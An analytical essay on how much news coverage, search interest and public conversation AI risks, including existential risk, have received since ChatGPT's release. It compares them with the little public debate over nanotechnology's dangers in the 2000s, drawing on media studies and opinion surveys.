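OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and news coverage of AI grew almost at once. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after it. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that need no subscription. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They describe this in their summary as a tenfold rise, but it is a little over sixfold. Even that may be too high, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles they collected came from the first six months.

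To find talk of danger, they used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or somebody being at risk. They then counted the articles in which a sentence about AI had at least one danger-related label. The share rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it. Multiplying by the monthly averages gives the number of such articles:

132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 a month before, and 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 a month after.

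The number of articles with some talk of danger therefore rose more than sevenfold, mostly because there was much more news about AI. If the share of AI articles that talked of danger had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 such articles a month.

The tone changed more than these shares suggest. The software also picked up sentences in which AI protects people from a danger, so two annotators read 400 sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of this increase came from sentences about fraud and other specific abuses. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to around 30% of the sentences, but a writer who warns of "the dangers of AI" may mean extinction or nothing in particular, so these results don't show how many sentences were about catastrophe.

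### The share of news about catastrophe

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give the best available figure in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of world news for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only articles from national outlets rated for political leaning, which left 163,314. Paywalls and dead links reduced the sample to 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

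OpenAI's language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised every harm in them. It found harms in 16,312 articles, or 38% of the sample. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, agreeing almost perfectly, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could count in several categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harm |
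|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images and abuse | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category covered human extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. It contained about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the AI articles in the sample.

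That figure includes passing mentions. The articles reported nearly three harms each on average, so a story about copyright with one sentence on extinction would count. But the figure leaves out some catastrophic risks, because the researchers put AI's help with chemical or biological weapons under content safety. Even if every content safety article were about these weapons, the two categories together would make up less than 6% of AI coverage.

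GPT-4o also made many mistakes. Its overall score for agreement with the human coders was 0.60, where 1 is perfect, so the researchers reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the examples that the humans put there. In some of these, only a little over 60% of the model's own choices were right. Missed examples make a category look too small and wrong inclusions make it look too big, so the errors partly cancel. If the model found 70% of the existential examples and 65% of its choices were right, the corrected share would be:

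7.2% × 0.65 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 6.7%.

The true share could be a few points higher or lower, but existential risk would still come far behind jobs, deception and privacy.

The share varied little by place or politics. It was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

The same three researchers got better results from GPT-4o in a study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used the seven broad categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The model's agreement score with human coders rose to 0.90. Of 31,252 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, 12,385 (40%) reported harm. In every country the most common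 category was either malicious use or social, economic and environmental harm.

However, the broader categories make the catastrophic risks harder to find. About 20% of the American articles that reported harm fell under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", which ranges from ordinary malfunctions to AI that escapes human control. Within this category, right-leaning American outlets wrote about the annihilation of humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about how easily people can bypass ChatGPT's guardrails. So 20% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of these articles about loss of control. The study is also a weak check on the 27-country study, because both used the same database and covered the same months, so they must share many articles.

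Neither study could include articles behind paywalls, and some of the newspapers they missed may have covered existential risk more. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme in all three, but the description gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how much of the coverage they took up.

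At least in Sweden, opinion pages give more space to long-term danger from AI than news pages do. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion articles that mentioned AI, 74 of which were mainly about it. Three academics divided the 74 between them and judged whether risk was part of each article's core argument. They found that 32 articles did not argue about risk, 31 were about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 11 were about long-term risks, which the researchers defined as hypothetical or existential.

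The 11 articles on "hypothetical" risks make up 15% of the opinion articles, about five times the 2.8% in the news sample, although such risks need not be catastrophic. Academics wrote eight of the 11 on their own, and politicians and campaigning organisations wrote none. Four came from the same mathematician. None of the articles by computer scientists was about long-term risk. With so few articles, one frequent contributor can noticeably change how much a country's newspapers discuss these risks.

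Seven percent of the articles about harm is not obviously too few. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2024 what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. By that comparison, the subject got, if anything, more attention in the news than among researchers. Someone who accepts a 5% or 10% chance of extinction would probably still think there was too little coverage. All these collections of articles end by October 2024, so they leave out the warnings that AI companies' employees gave in 2026, which may well have raised the share.

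### What searches measure

Ryazanov and colleagues note that searches for "AI", like news coverage, rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Two open letters in 2023 then gave people a reason to look up the gravest risks. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

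Few people seem to have searched for information about AI extinction risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. These searches peaked when the May statement came out and grew unevenly over the whole period, but they stayed extremely low. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time, after years near zero.

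Google Trends sets the highest point on each graph at 100, however many searches that was, so "extremely low" only has a meaning in comparison with something else. Suppose one term peaks at 50 searches per million and another at 5,000. The first term reaches 100 and appears to show a burst of interest when graphed alone, but it reaches only 1 and looks flat when graphed with the second. Both graphs are correct, so a campaigner or a sceptic could choose the one that supports their case.

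The choice of search phrase matters at least as much. A frightened person is more likely to type "will AI kill us" or "AI takeover" than "AI extinction", so the total for all such phrases could be many times higher than for "AI extinction" alone. The comparison with suicide is also a little unfair, because somebody who hears about a boy's death will want to know who he was and what happened, while the statement on extinction was short enough for newspapers to print in full, which left readers less to look up.

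Search data may also be getting less useful as a measure of public interest in AI risk. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and Google's figures don't include the questions people ask chatbots about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the result, since they argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and a limited guide to lasting interest. The low level of searches for "AI extinction" is good evidence that the 2023 letters did not set off a rush to learn about the subject under that name, but weaker evidence that people didn't care.

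Their series stops in September 2025, so it doesn't show whether the warnings of 2026 led more people to search. Comparing a newer graph with theirs by eye would not settle this. If searches for "AI extinction" reached a new record in 2026, Google would set that record at 100 and scale down every earlier point, including the peak of May 2023. A fair test would add a term with steadier search volume to the same graph and measure both years against it.

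### Conversation, and what people have heard

The most direct way to measure everyday discussion would be to ask a random sample of people how often they talk about AI's risks with family, friends or colleagues. Such surveys seem to be very rare, although pollsters have asked many other questions about AI. A good survey would ask about AI in general and its risks separately, because colleagues comparing chatbots are talking about AI but probably not about its risks.

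The nearest substitute is what people say they have heard or read. In February 2026, 48% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read a lot about AI, and another 48% had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot was 26% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The yearly rise slowed from about seven points to one in 2026, but Pew also dropped a short introduction to the question that year, which may have affected the figure.

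A second series also suggests that awareness has levelled off. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of adults had heard, read or seen a lot or a great deal about AI in February and March. In June and July it was 43%, a difference well within the margin of error. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and their answers were only moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean that the first answers perfectly predicted the second). This is no doubt partly because some had heard more in the meantime, but people also seem unsure what counts as "a lot".

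People who use AI most have also heard the most about it. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 47% had heard little or nothing about it, compared with 9% of heavy users. This suggests that some of what people hear is practical talk about the products. When Pew Research Center asked people what technology they first thought of when they thought of AI, 29% said chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 4% gave a negative view of AI. People were asked to name a technology, not a danger, but their answers do show that someone who has heard a lot about AI may mainly have heard about ChatGPT.

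These figures set a loose upper limit on the share of adults who often discuss AI's risks. In the summer, 24% had heard only a little or nothing about AI, so they are very unlikely to have discussed its risks often. Among the other three-quarters, the share who do could be large or tiny.

### Do people think AI gets too much attention?

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 36% thought people were making AI a smaller deal than it really is, 21% thought a bigger deal, and 36% thought people were describing it about right (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

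Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, found this notable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, Yam described reading 17 headlines about AI every day and feeling "a little saturated", and thought that much of the debate took place in elite circles of industry leaders, policymakers and other insiders. People who follow AI for a living may therefore be poor judges of whether everyone else has heard enough about it.

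Pew asked about AI in general, so the result does not show that 36% want to hear more about risk. Somebody who thinks people underestimate AI's benefits for medicine would give the same answer as somebody who fears extinction. People can also be tired of hearing about AI, or of seeing AI features in every app, and still think politicians are ignoring a very important issue. In a survey of 2,000 adults by the commercial pollster Talker Research (2026), 54% were "getting tired of hearing" about AI, and 46% thought it was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape.

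The news also seems to have emphasized jobs more, and the loss of human skills less, than people worried about AI did. In the same June 2025 Pew survey, 57% of the public rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. When asked to explain why in their own words, 27% of this group said AI would erode human abilities and relationships, the most common reason. Another 17% mentioned loss of control, which seems to have included slow regulation as well as machines escaping human control, and 9% mentioned jobs. In the 27-country news sample, about 25% of the articles that reported harm included economic harms, and 14% included cognitive ones. The survey and news categories do not match exactly, so the comparison is approximate.

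AI and its effects on work, politics and privacy get plenty of attention. Catastrophe gets much less coverage. About 4,500 of the 163,314 articles in Allaham and colleagues' study mentioned existential risk, assuming the articles they could not open were like the ones they could. Across 277 outlets and 34 months, that is roughly one article per outlet every two months, or somewhat more if the database missed some. Someone who follows a single news site would see the idea often enough to recognise it in a poll, but could easily go weeks without seeing it.

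## Nanotechnology: heavy funding, little public debate

From roughly 2000 to 2004, a few well-known people warned that nanotechnology might destroy the living world, while governments were putting billions of dollars into the field. Most people never noticed the warnings, and little discussion followed.

### From Drexler's warning to grey goo

Eric Drexler gave the first popular warning about nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Much of the book was about the good that molecular machines might do, but it also warned of grey goo. Nanotechnology and its dangers remained somewhat fringe topics until the late 1990s. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Wired* and argued that scientists should give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, came out in 2002.

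Governments, meanwhile, were spending heavily on nanotechnology. The United States had spent more than $14 billion on its National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2000, according to Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011), in *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*. Lorenzet (2012), in *Fear of being irrelevant?*, puts government spending worldwide at over $65.7 billion between 2000 and 2011. Supporters talked about new materials, better medicines and faster computers. They worried less about grey goo than about public rejection. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired the American government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, recalls in The Conversation that people in the field feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

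They had some reason to. At a United Nations summit in Johannesburg in August 2002, the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on nanomaterials. *Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement* describes how protesters later scrawled "No Nano" on the old fortress in Grenoble, a French research city. Environmental extremists also bombed researchers.

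The grey goo scare began in 2003 with a leak. Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, had read an ETC Group report on nanotechnology and decided to bring together experts from both sides of the debate. When news of the meeting got out, The Independent recounts, newspapers seized on grey goo, the least likely danger, and wrongly reported it as the Prince's main concern. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* describes grey goo on front pages around the world. The Prince replied in a newspaper article in July 2004, and Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004) quotes his denial that he had ever used the expression. *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology* asks for "proper attention" to the risks and welcomes a study by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering.

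That study came out the same month and helped move the discussion from runaway machines to the safety of nanomaterials. It concluded that regulators should treat a substance in nano form as a new chemical, because a familiar material can behave differently when its particles are small enough. Animal studies also pointed to possible harm. In March 2004 the scientist Eva Oberdörster announced that buckyballs, tiny spheres of carbon, had damaged the brains of fish. In 2008 British and American researchers found that one type of carbon nanotube caused asbestos-like reactions in rodents.

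### How much the newspapers covered the risks

Andrew Laing, who ran the media research firm Cormex, counted news items in leading American and Canadian outlets in 2004, the year of the Prince's article. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* reports that, on average, an outlet published slightly more than one substantial item a month on nanotechnology. The 12 American publications in the survey averaged eight a month on stem cell research and just over two on agricultural biotechnology.

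More than half of the American nanotechnology items appeared in the business pages. About 71% mentioned a benefit and 24% mentioned a risk, so each outlet averaged about three items a year that mentioned a risk. The most common risk, in 35% of cases, was that investors might lose their money.

The longest count is by Friedman and Egolf (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*. They searched 20 American newspapers, nine British ones and two wire services from 2000 to 2009, and kept the articles that contained information about health or environmental risks. Chemistry World reported their average as about 37 articles a year in each country, but it is the average for both countries together:

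248 American + 119 British = 367 articles, and 367 ÷ 10 = 36.7 a year.

The 31 outlets averaged 1.2 articles each per year. One wire service, United Press International, published 78 of the 367 articles, and The New York Times published 33 over the decade. Only 4.1% of the articles, about 15, appeared on a front page.

Friedman and Egolf looked mainly at serious newspapers and left out television, tabloids, editorials and letters. This matters most for the grey goo scare, which may have received most of its coverage in papers they did not count. They found a cluster of six articles about the Prince's concerns in April 2003, which is hard to reconcile with ETC's front pages around the world unless most of those were in other papers. The omission probably matters less for coverage of toxicity, because an earlier British study found most articles on nanotechnology's risks in the serious press.

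The 367 articles made up 5.9% of everything in these outlets that contained the word "nanotechnology". The share for AI in the 27-country study was 38%, but that study counted harms of every kind. Laing's 24%, which also covers risks of every kind, is a better comparison, but still well below the figure for AI.

Three narratives ran through the coverage, and a single article could belong to more than one.

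- Runaway technology, meaning grey goo and self-replicating robots, was prominent from about 2000 to 2004. It came up in 105 articles, or half of the British ones and 18.5% of the American ones.
- Scientific studies of health and environmental effects took over from about 2004. Nearly three-quarters of all the articles discussed health risks, though usually in general terms.
- Regulation became a theme in Britain in 2004 and in the United States a year later. It appeared in 43.6% of the articles, most of which included calls for new or tighter rules.

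The 105 articles on runaway technology amount to about one per outlet every three years. In the early 2020s, news sites mentioned existential risk from AI about once every two months, so their readers were far more likely to come across that risk than newspaper readers of the 2000s were to come across the gravest fears about nanotechnology.

American outlets published 36 stories about nanotechnology's risks in 2005 and 57 in 2006, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* (2007). The number had fallen to 17 by 2009. Friedman and Egolf note that almost all of the American science writers who wrote these stories had left their newspapers or wire services by then.

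German readers saw more about nanotechnology, but little more about its dangers. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) counted 1,696 articles in nine newspapers and magazines from 2000 to 2007, or about two a month in each. Most were about research and its benefits.

### Who had heard of nanotechnology

Most surveys asked people to judge their own awareness, as Pew Research Center does for AI. The Wilson Center cites an American survey from 2004. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) gives results from yearly American telephone polls, and *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports answers to a similar question asked online in December 2006. In Europe, the European Commission ran a survey in 2010, and *Understanding public perception of nanomaterials and their safety in the EU* (Tengler, Hamanová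 and colleagues, 2020) reports one from 2020.

| Place and date | Result |
|---|---|
| United States, 2004 | 80% had heard little or nothing |
| United States, December 2006 | 81% had heard little or nothing, including 53% nothing |
| United States, yearly, 2006 to 2009 | 42%, 42%, 49% and 37% had heard nothing |
| Europe, February 2010 | 55% had never heard of nanotechnology |
| Five EU countries, February 2020 | About 35% had not heard of nanomaterials |

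American awareness seems to have hardly changed between 2004 and the end of 2006, although American coverage of the risks peaked in 2006. The telephone polls suggest at most a small rise by 2009. In Europe, the increase by 2020 looks real. Tengler and colleagues found it by comparing their results with the Commission's surveys of 2005 and 2010. However, their online panels covered only five countries, and people who join such panels may read more about technology than others do.

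People who had heard of nanotechnology did not necessarily know much about it. Tengler and colleagues say general awareness of what nanomaterials are and how they behave is very low, even though these materials are used in car tyres, cosmetics and food packaging.

Search data also suggest little public interest. Lorenzet found in Google Trends data that worldwide search interest in nanotechnology fell steadily from 2004 and never reached the level of biotechnology or climate change. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because Google measures a term's share of all searches and early internet users probably included more scientists and engineers. But related searches were for things like journals, definitions and engineering applications, so the people searching were mostly students and professionals. Lorenzet calls nanotechnology an "internal" controversy, one that scientists, officials and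 ethicists carried on among themselves.

### How people judged something they barely knew

Although there was little public debate about nanotechnology, people gave opinions when pollsters asked whether its benefits would outweigh its risks. Terre Satterfield and colleagues reviewed 22 surveys conducted in North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009. In the 11 that asked a comparable question about familiarity, just over half of respondents said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology, with figures ranging from 25% to 71%. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one, according to *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), a University of California summary of the review.

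The ratio alone makes respondents look more favorable than they were, because 44% had no opinion. If the other 56% had all taken a side, about 42% of respondents would have sided with benefits and 14% with risks. Satterfield considered such a large undecided group unusual and thought opinion could still shift in either direction.

People who knew little about nanotechnology seem to have judged it favourably because of their views on technology in general. In discussion groups in the United States and Britain that Pidgeon and colleagues describe, people thought new technology usually makes life better and assumed that nanotechnology would too. In a review, Besley adds that trust and general attitudes to science often predicted people's views better than how much they had heard about nanotechnology. Such opinions are easy to change. In one early telephone experiment Besley describes, researchers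 gave people one of ten descriptions of nanotechnology, and a description containing only risks or only benefits changed the balance of their answers.

People who knew more about nanotechnology viewed it more favourably, probably because people who worry less about a range of issues are also more likely to read about new technology. In the survey by Braman and colleagues, 81% of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. Such polls seemed to support the hope of many scientists and officials that people would become more favourable as they learned more. But the people who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private guns and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology can't have changed their views on gay marriage.

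To separate the two explanations, Braman and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,862 American adults. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks, in random order. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

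The researchers had also measured people's values on two scales. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences of rank and dislike restrictions on markets. "Egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and collective responsibility, and tend to distrust industry.

| Group | Average without information | Average with information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
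| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information made no difference on average, because it moved people in opposite directions. The two groups did not clearly disagree without it, but with it each moved 0.16 points toward its members' usual view of industrial risks. In a second experiment, which the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) published in a research brief, people's reactions to experts depended less on what the experts knew than on what values the experts seemed to have.

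The two groups moved apart by a modest 0.32 points on a scale three points wide, or about a tenth of its range. The 350 people who read the information were spread over four types, so each average comes from perhaps 90 people. The risk paragraph covered inhaled particles, harm to the environment and invisible spying devices, but left out weapons and self-replicating machines. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that balanced information about nanomaterials can divide people, but it does not show how they would react to a warning about extinction.

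Braman and colleagues thought nanotechnology might become a subject of political conflict, as nuclear power had. That had not happened by the time Harthorn (2018) summarized the research and described public views as stable over time. Most people never received the information that divided the experiment's participants, so this stability does not refute the experiment.

### Why the backlash never came

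Nerlich (2018) wrote in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* that "nano never provoked the public outcry that academics anticipated." One explanation is that nearly everything people heard about it was good news. Sharon Friedman told Chemistry World that governments, universities and companies had done a great deal of "cheerleading". She said reporters had little incentive to follow up the risks when few incidents occurred and many scientists were positive.

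The lack of a widely publicized accident probably mattered more. Coverage of genetically modified food and nuclear power had shown how quickly one event can change opinion, and some incidents involving nanotechnology could have done the same. In 2006 a German company recalled a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano after it made people ill. Friedman and Egolf found six articles about the recall. In August 2009 researchers described two deaths and five serious illnesses among workers at a Chinese paint factory that used nanoparticles. None of the American newspapers in the study covered it, and in Britain the story soon disappeared. Friedman and Egolf suspect that editors saw little news in an industrial accident in China involving a technology that few readers knew. The harm was as serious as in many famous accidents, but the victims were far away and the public was not already worried about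 nanotechnology.

Trust is a third explanation. In Big Think's *Experts More Worried about Nanotech than Public*, the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet argues that Americans defer to scientists and regulators until rival politicians or campaigners tie an issue to religion, the environment or another strong value. Few did so for nanotechnology. Greenpeace and other environmental groups mostly stayed in the discussion with scientists and officials, unlike in the fight over biotechnology. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because people in several of the discussion projects that Pidgeon and colleagues mention were sceptical of both government and industry. In the 2020 European survey, people trusted scientists and health authorities most for information about nanomaterials, and politicians and manufacturers least.

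Maynard gives more credit to the people who managed the technology. Officials and researchers consulted outside experts, campaigners and members of the public early, and in Maynard's view this laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive. A 2003 American law required some of this consultation. Yet half the public had never heard of nanotechnology, so consultation can't have reassured most people directly. It may have helped indirectly, by leading to better safety standards or keeping campaigners involved in the discussions. Robin Williams, who directed a technology studies institute at the University of Edinburgh, told Chemistry World there was little evidence that involving the public early makes a technology more acceptable.

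Pidgeon and colleagues interpret these facts using a theory called the social amplification of risk. It holds that public alarm grows when several things come together, such as a striking event, heavy news coverage, a failure by a company or regulator, and somebody to blame. When these are missing, a society may play a risk down. They suggest that nanotechnology was such an "attenuated hazard", and cite interviews in South Carolina which showed that people had barely thought about its risks.

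This is right only if the risk deserved more attention than it got. A US survey by Dietram Scheufele and colleagues supports the idea that it did. Nanotechnology researchers were more worried than the public about health and the environment, which is unusual for a new technology. In the articles Friedman and Egolf studied, university scientists and engineers also raised the risks more often than campaigners did.

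*Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (2015) found the opposite. In its survey, 65.7% of the public saw a risk to health, compared with 26.7% of academics and 5% of people in business. The public was also more worried about all five products in the survey, and 84.8% saw a risk in using nanotechnology in food. The two surveys asked different questions several years apart, so opinion may not have reversed. People with no strong feelings about nanotechnology may still have disliked the idea of having it in their food.

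Tengler and colleagues found a similar split within a single survey. About a quarter of Europeans were worried about how nanomaterials might affect their lives, roughly as many as worried about computers or social networks. About two-thirds were concerned when asked about direct contact with nanomaterials. Polls on AI also find high concern once an interviewer names a danger.

The low level of public concern will have been reasonable if nanomaterials turn out to be mostly safe. Regulators have found reasons for caution about particular materials, but nothing on the scale of asbestos has come to light.

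### Why talk of atomically precise manufacturing faded

The gravest fears disappeared from public debate before they disappeared among specialists. By about 2005, newspaper coverage had largely shifted from runaway machines to toxic particles. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, both researchers and the public ranked "nanobots" lowest among the risks of nanotechnology in the American survey by Scheufele and colleagues. People who study existential risk kept discussing atomically precise manufacturing for several more years, as the 2008 Oxford survey shows, and turned to other subjects after about 2010. The public and these specialists may have stopped discussing such fears for different reasons.

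Scientific doubt works best as an explanation of the newspapers' coverage. Richard Smalley had objected to Drexler's machines in 2001, and the Royal Society's study gave journalists a more solid subject just when interest in the Prince was highest. Doubt explains the specialists' views less well, because they knew about the dispute when they answered the 2008 survey and still put nanotechnology weapons among the most likely causes of extinction.

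Slow progress is a better reason for the specialists to have changed their minds. Someone who thought in 1990 that assemblers might arrive within 20 or 30 years had good grounds by 2015 to expect them later, if at all. The specialists also had little to lose by leaving the subject to a few observers because, barring a large secret programme, people who follow the field closely would probably notice progress well before anyone had a dangerous machine.

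Stigma may have reduced both research and discussion, but its effect is harder to assess. Scientists and companies feared that alarm would damage a young industry, which gave them a motive to treat self-replicating machines as science fiction and to keep their distance from Drexler. Even the Prince took care to deny believing in them. A young chemist who wanted a grant would have had little reason to take up the subject. But chemists who thought the idea was wrong would also have avoided it, so the effect of stigma is difficult to separate from that of honest doubt.

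AI can't explain the first decline, because few people were worried about AI in 2004, but it probably explains much of the second. Few people worked on existential risk, and many of them had studied both technologies. Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology first on his list in 2002, but his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, was about AI. As AI improved, it became harder to justify studying a nanotechnology machine that nobody knew how to build.

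Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed, but the answer affects how to interpret the specialists' silence. If slow progress and the rise of AI were the main causes, specialists moved to the more urgent problem and would presumably return if the chemistry advanced. If stigma was the main cause, their silence is poor evidence that the danger is small. The timing suggests that slow progress and AI mattered more, at least for the specialists. But if AI speeds up research in chemistry and engineering, their reasons for waiting may weaken, because a working machine could follow the first signs of progress much sooner than they assumed.

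There was little public debate about either kind of nanotechnology in 2025 and 2026. All technology together got only 1% in Gallup's September 2026 poll, so nanotechnology's share must have been close to zero. Most discussion of nanomaterials is among toxicologists, regulators and manufacturers. The public seems to want to know more about them, since 87% of respondents in the 2020 survey wanted to be told when a product contains them. Harthorn warned in 2018 that the public makes almost no distinction between engineered nanomaterials, so a scandal over one product could damage the reputation of them all. Far fewer people discuss atomically precise manufacturing, and when they do, it is often as something a superintelligent AI might invent.

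## Why people who worry about AI seldom bring it up

In the 2000s many people could not have discussed the dangers of nanotechnology because they had never heard of it. Nearly everyone has heard of AI, and most people say its risks worry them, so their silence needs a different explanation. Psychologists and sociologists have suggested several, but hardly anyone has tested them on AI. Pollsters rarely ask how often people discuss AI's risks, but for years they have asked how often people discuss climate change, so much of the best evidence is about climate change.

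### Distance, scale and limited worry

A danger can seem distant because it lies far in the future, will happen to other people, or is hard to picture. Someone can think such a danger is serious and still never find a reason to mention it in everyday conversation.

People tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey in which about half of respondents saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% saw it as that risky for themselves. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and that only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. Most of these people were probably not thinking of extinction. An AI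 that killed everyone would kill the respondent too, so anyone with that in mind should rate both risks about the same, unless they expect it to happen after their own death.

Distance is a weak explanation for silence about AI in general. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 18% of Americans said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years. Sixty-nine percent thought it would weaken the bonds between people, a harm close to home. People also talk a great deal about wars and elections in countries they will never visit. Distance may have more effect on which AI risks people discuss than on whether they discuss any.

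Feelings may also not grow in proportion to the size of a disaster. In an experiment from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have pictured one oil-soaked bird and chosen an amount based on how that made them feel.

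Something similar may happen with AI. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), pollsters asked 2,000 American adults whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Sixty-six percent said human extinction was a good reason, 65% said the same of power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology, and 61% of changes to human society and values. Respondents could call two reasons good even if they thought one was far better. People who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do distinguished more between the risks. Among them, 79% considered extinction a good reason and 66% considered changes to society one, compared with 48% and 50% among the lowest scorers.

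Insensitivity to scale could explain why people worry only slightly more about extinction than about lesser harms. But it doesn't explain why they would talk less about extinction than about those harms, or why they would say little about AI's risks overall.

Another possibility is that people can only worry about so much, so rent and medical bills leave little room for AI. The closest test on AI compared its risks only with each other. Researchers showed more than 10,000 people various accounts of AI, and Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that job loss, bias and disinformation worried them more than future catastrophes did. The results were also evidence against the idea that stories of doom distract people from present harms. So worry about one AI risk does not simply push out worry about another, although worry about rent might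 still push out both. Even then, limited worry would explain AI's low rank in polls better than it would explain why people seldom mention it, because people often talk about things that don't worry them.

### The sense that talking is useless

People may also keep quiet because they think nothing they say will matter. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed, and 23% expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. Many people evidently expect companies to build something they want stopped or at least slowed down.

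People can expect AI to arrive without feeling powerless, since rules might still make it safer. Trippenbach and colleagues have more direct evidence of powerlessness from their research in five countries, where respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

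Climate research also suggests that people talk less about a problem when they feel helpless. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* cites a 2017 study in which people who discussed climate change more also felt more able to do something about it. But this is a correlation, and talking may have made them feel less helpless.

There is also some evidence against fatalism as an explanation. The people who scored best on the Future of Life Institute's quiz were the most likely to expect superhuman AI (77%), but they also thought about AI's long-term effects more often than others did. If they were fatalistic, it had not stopped them from thinking about the subject. People also complain about things they don't expect to change, such as the weather and the price of petrol.

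### Three barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues propose

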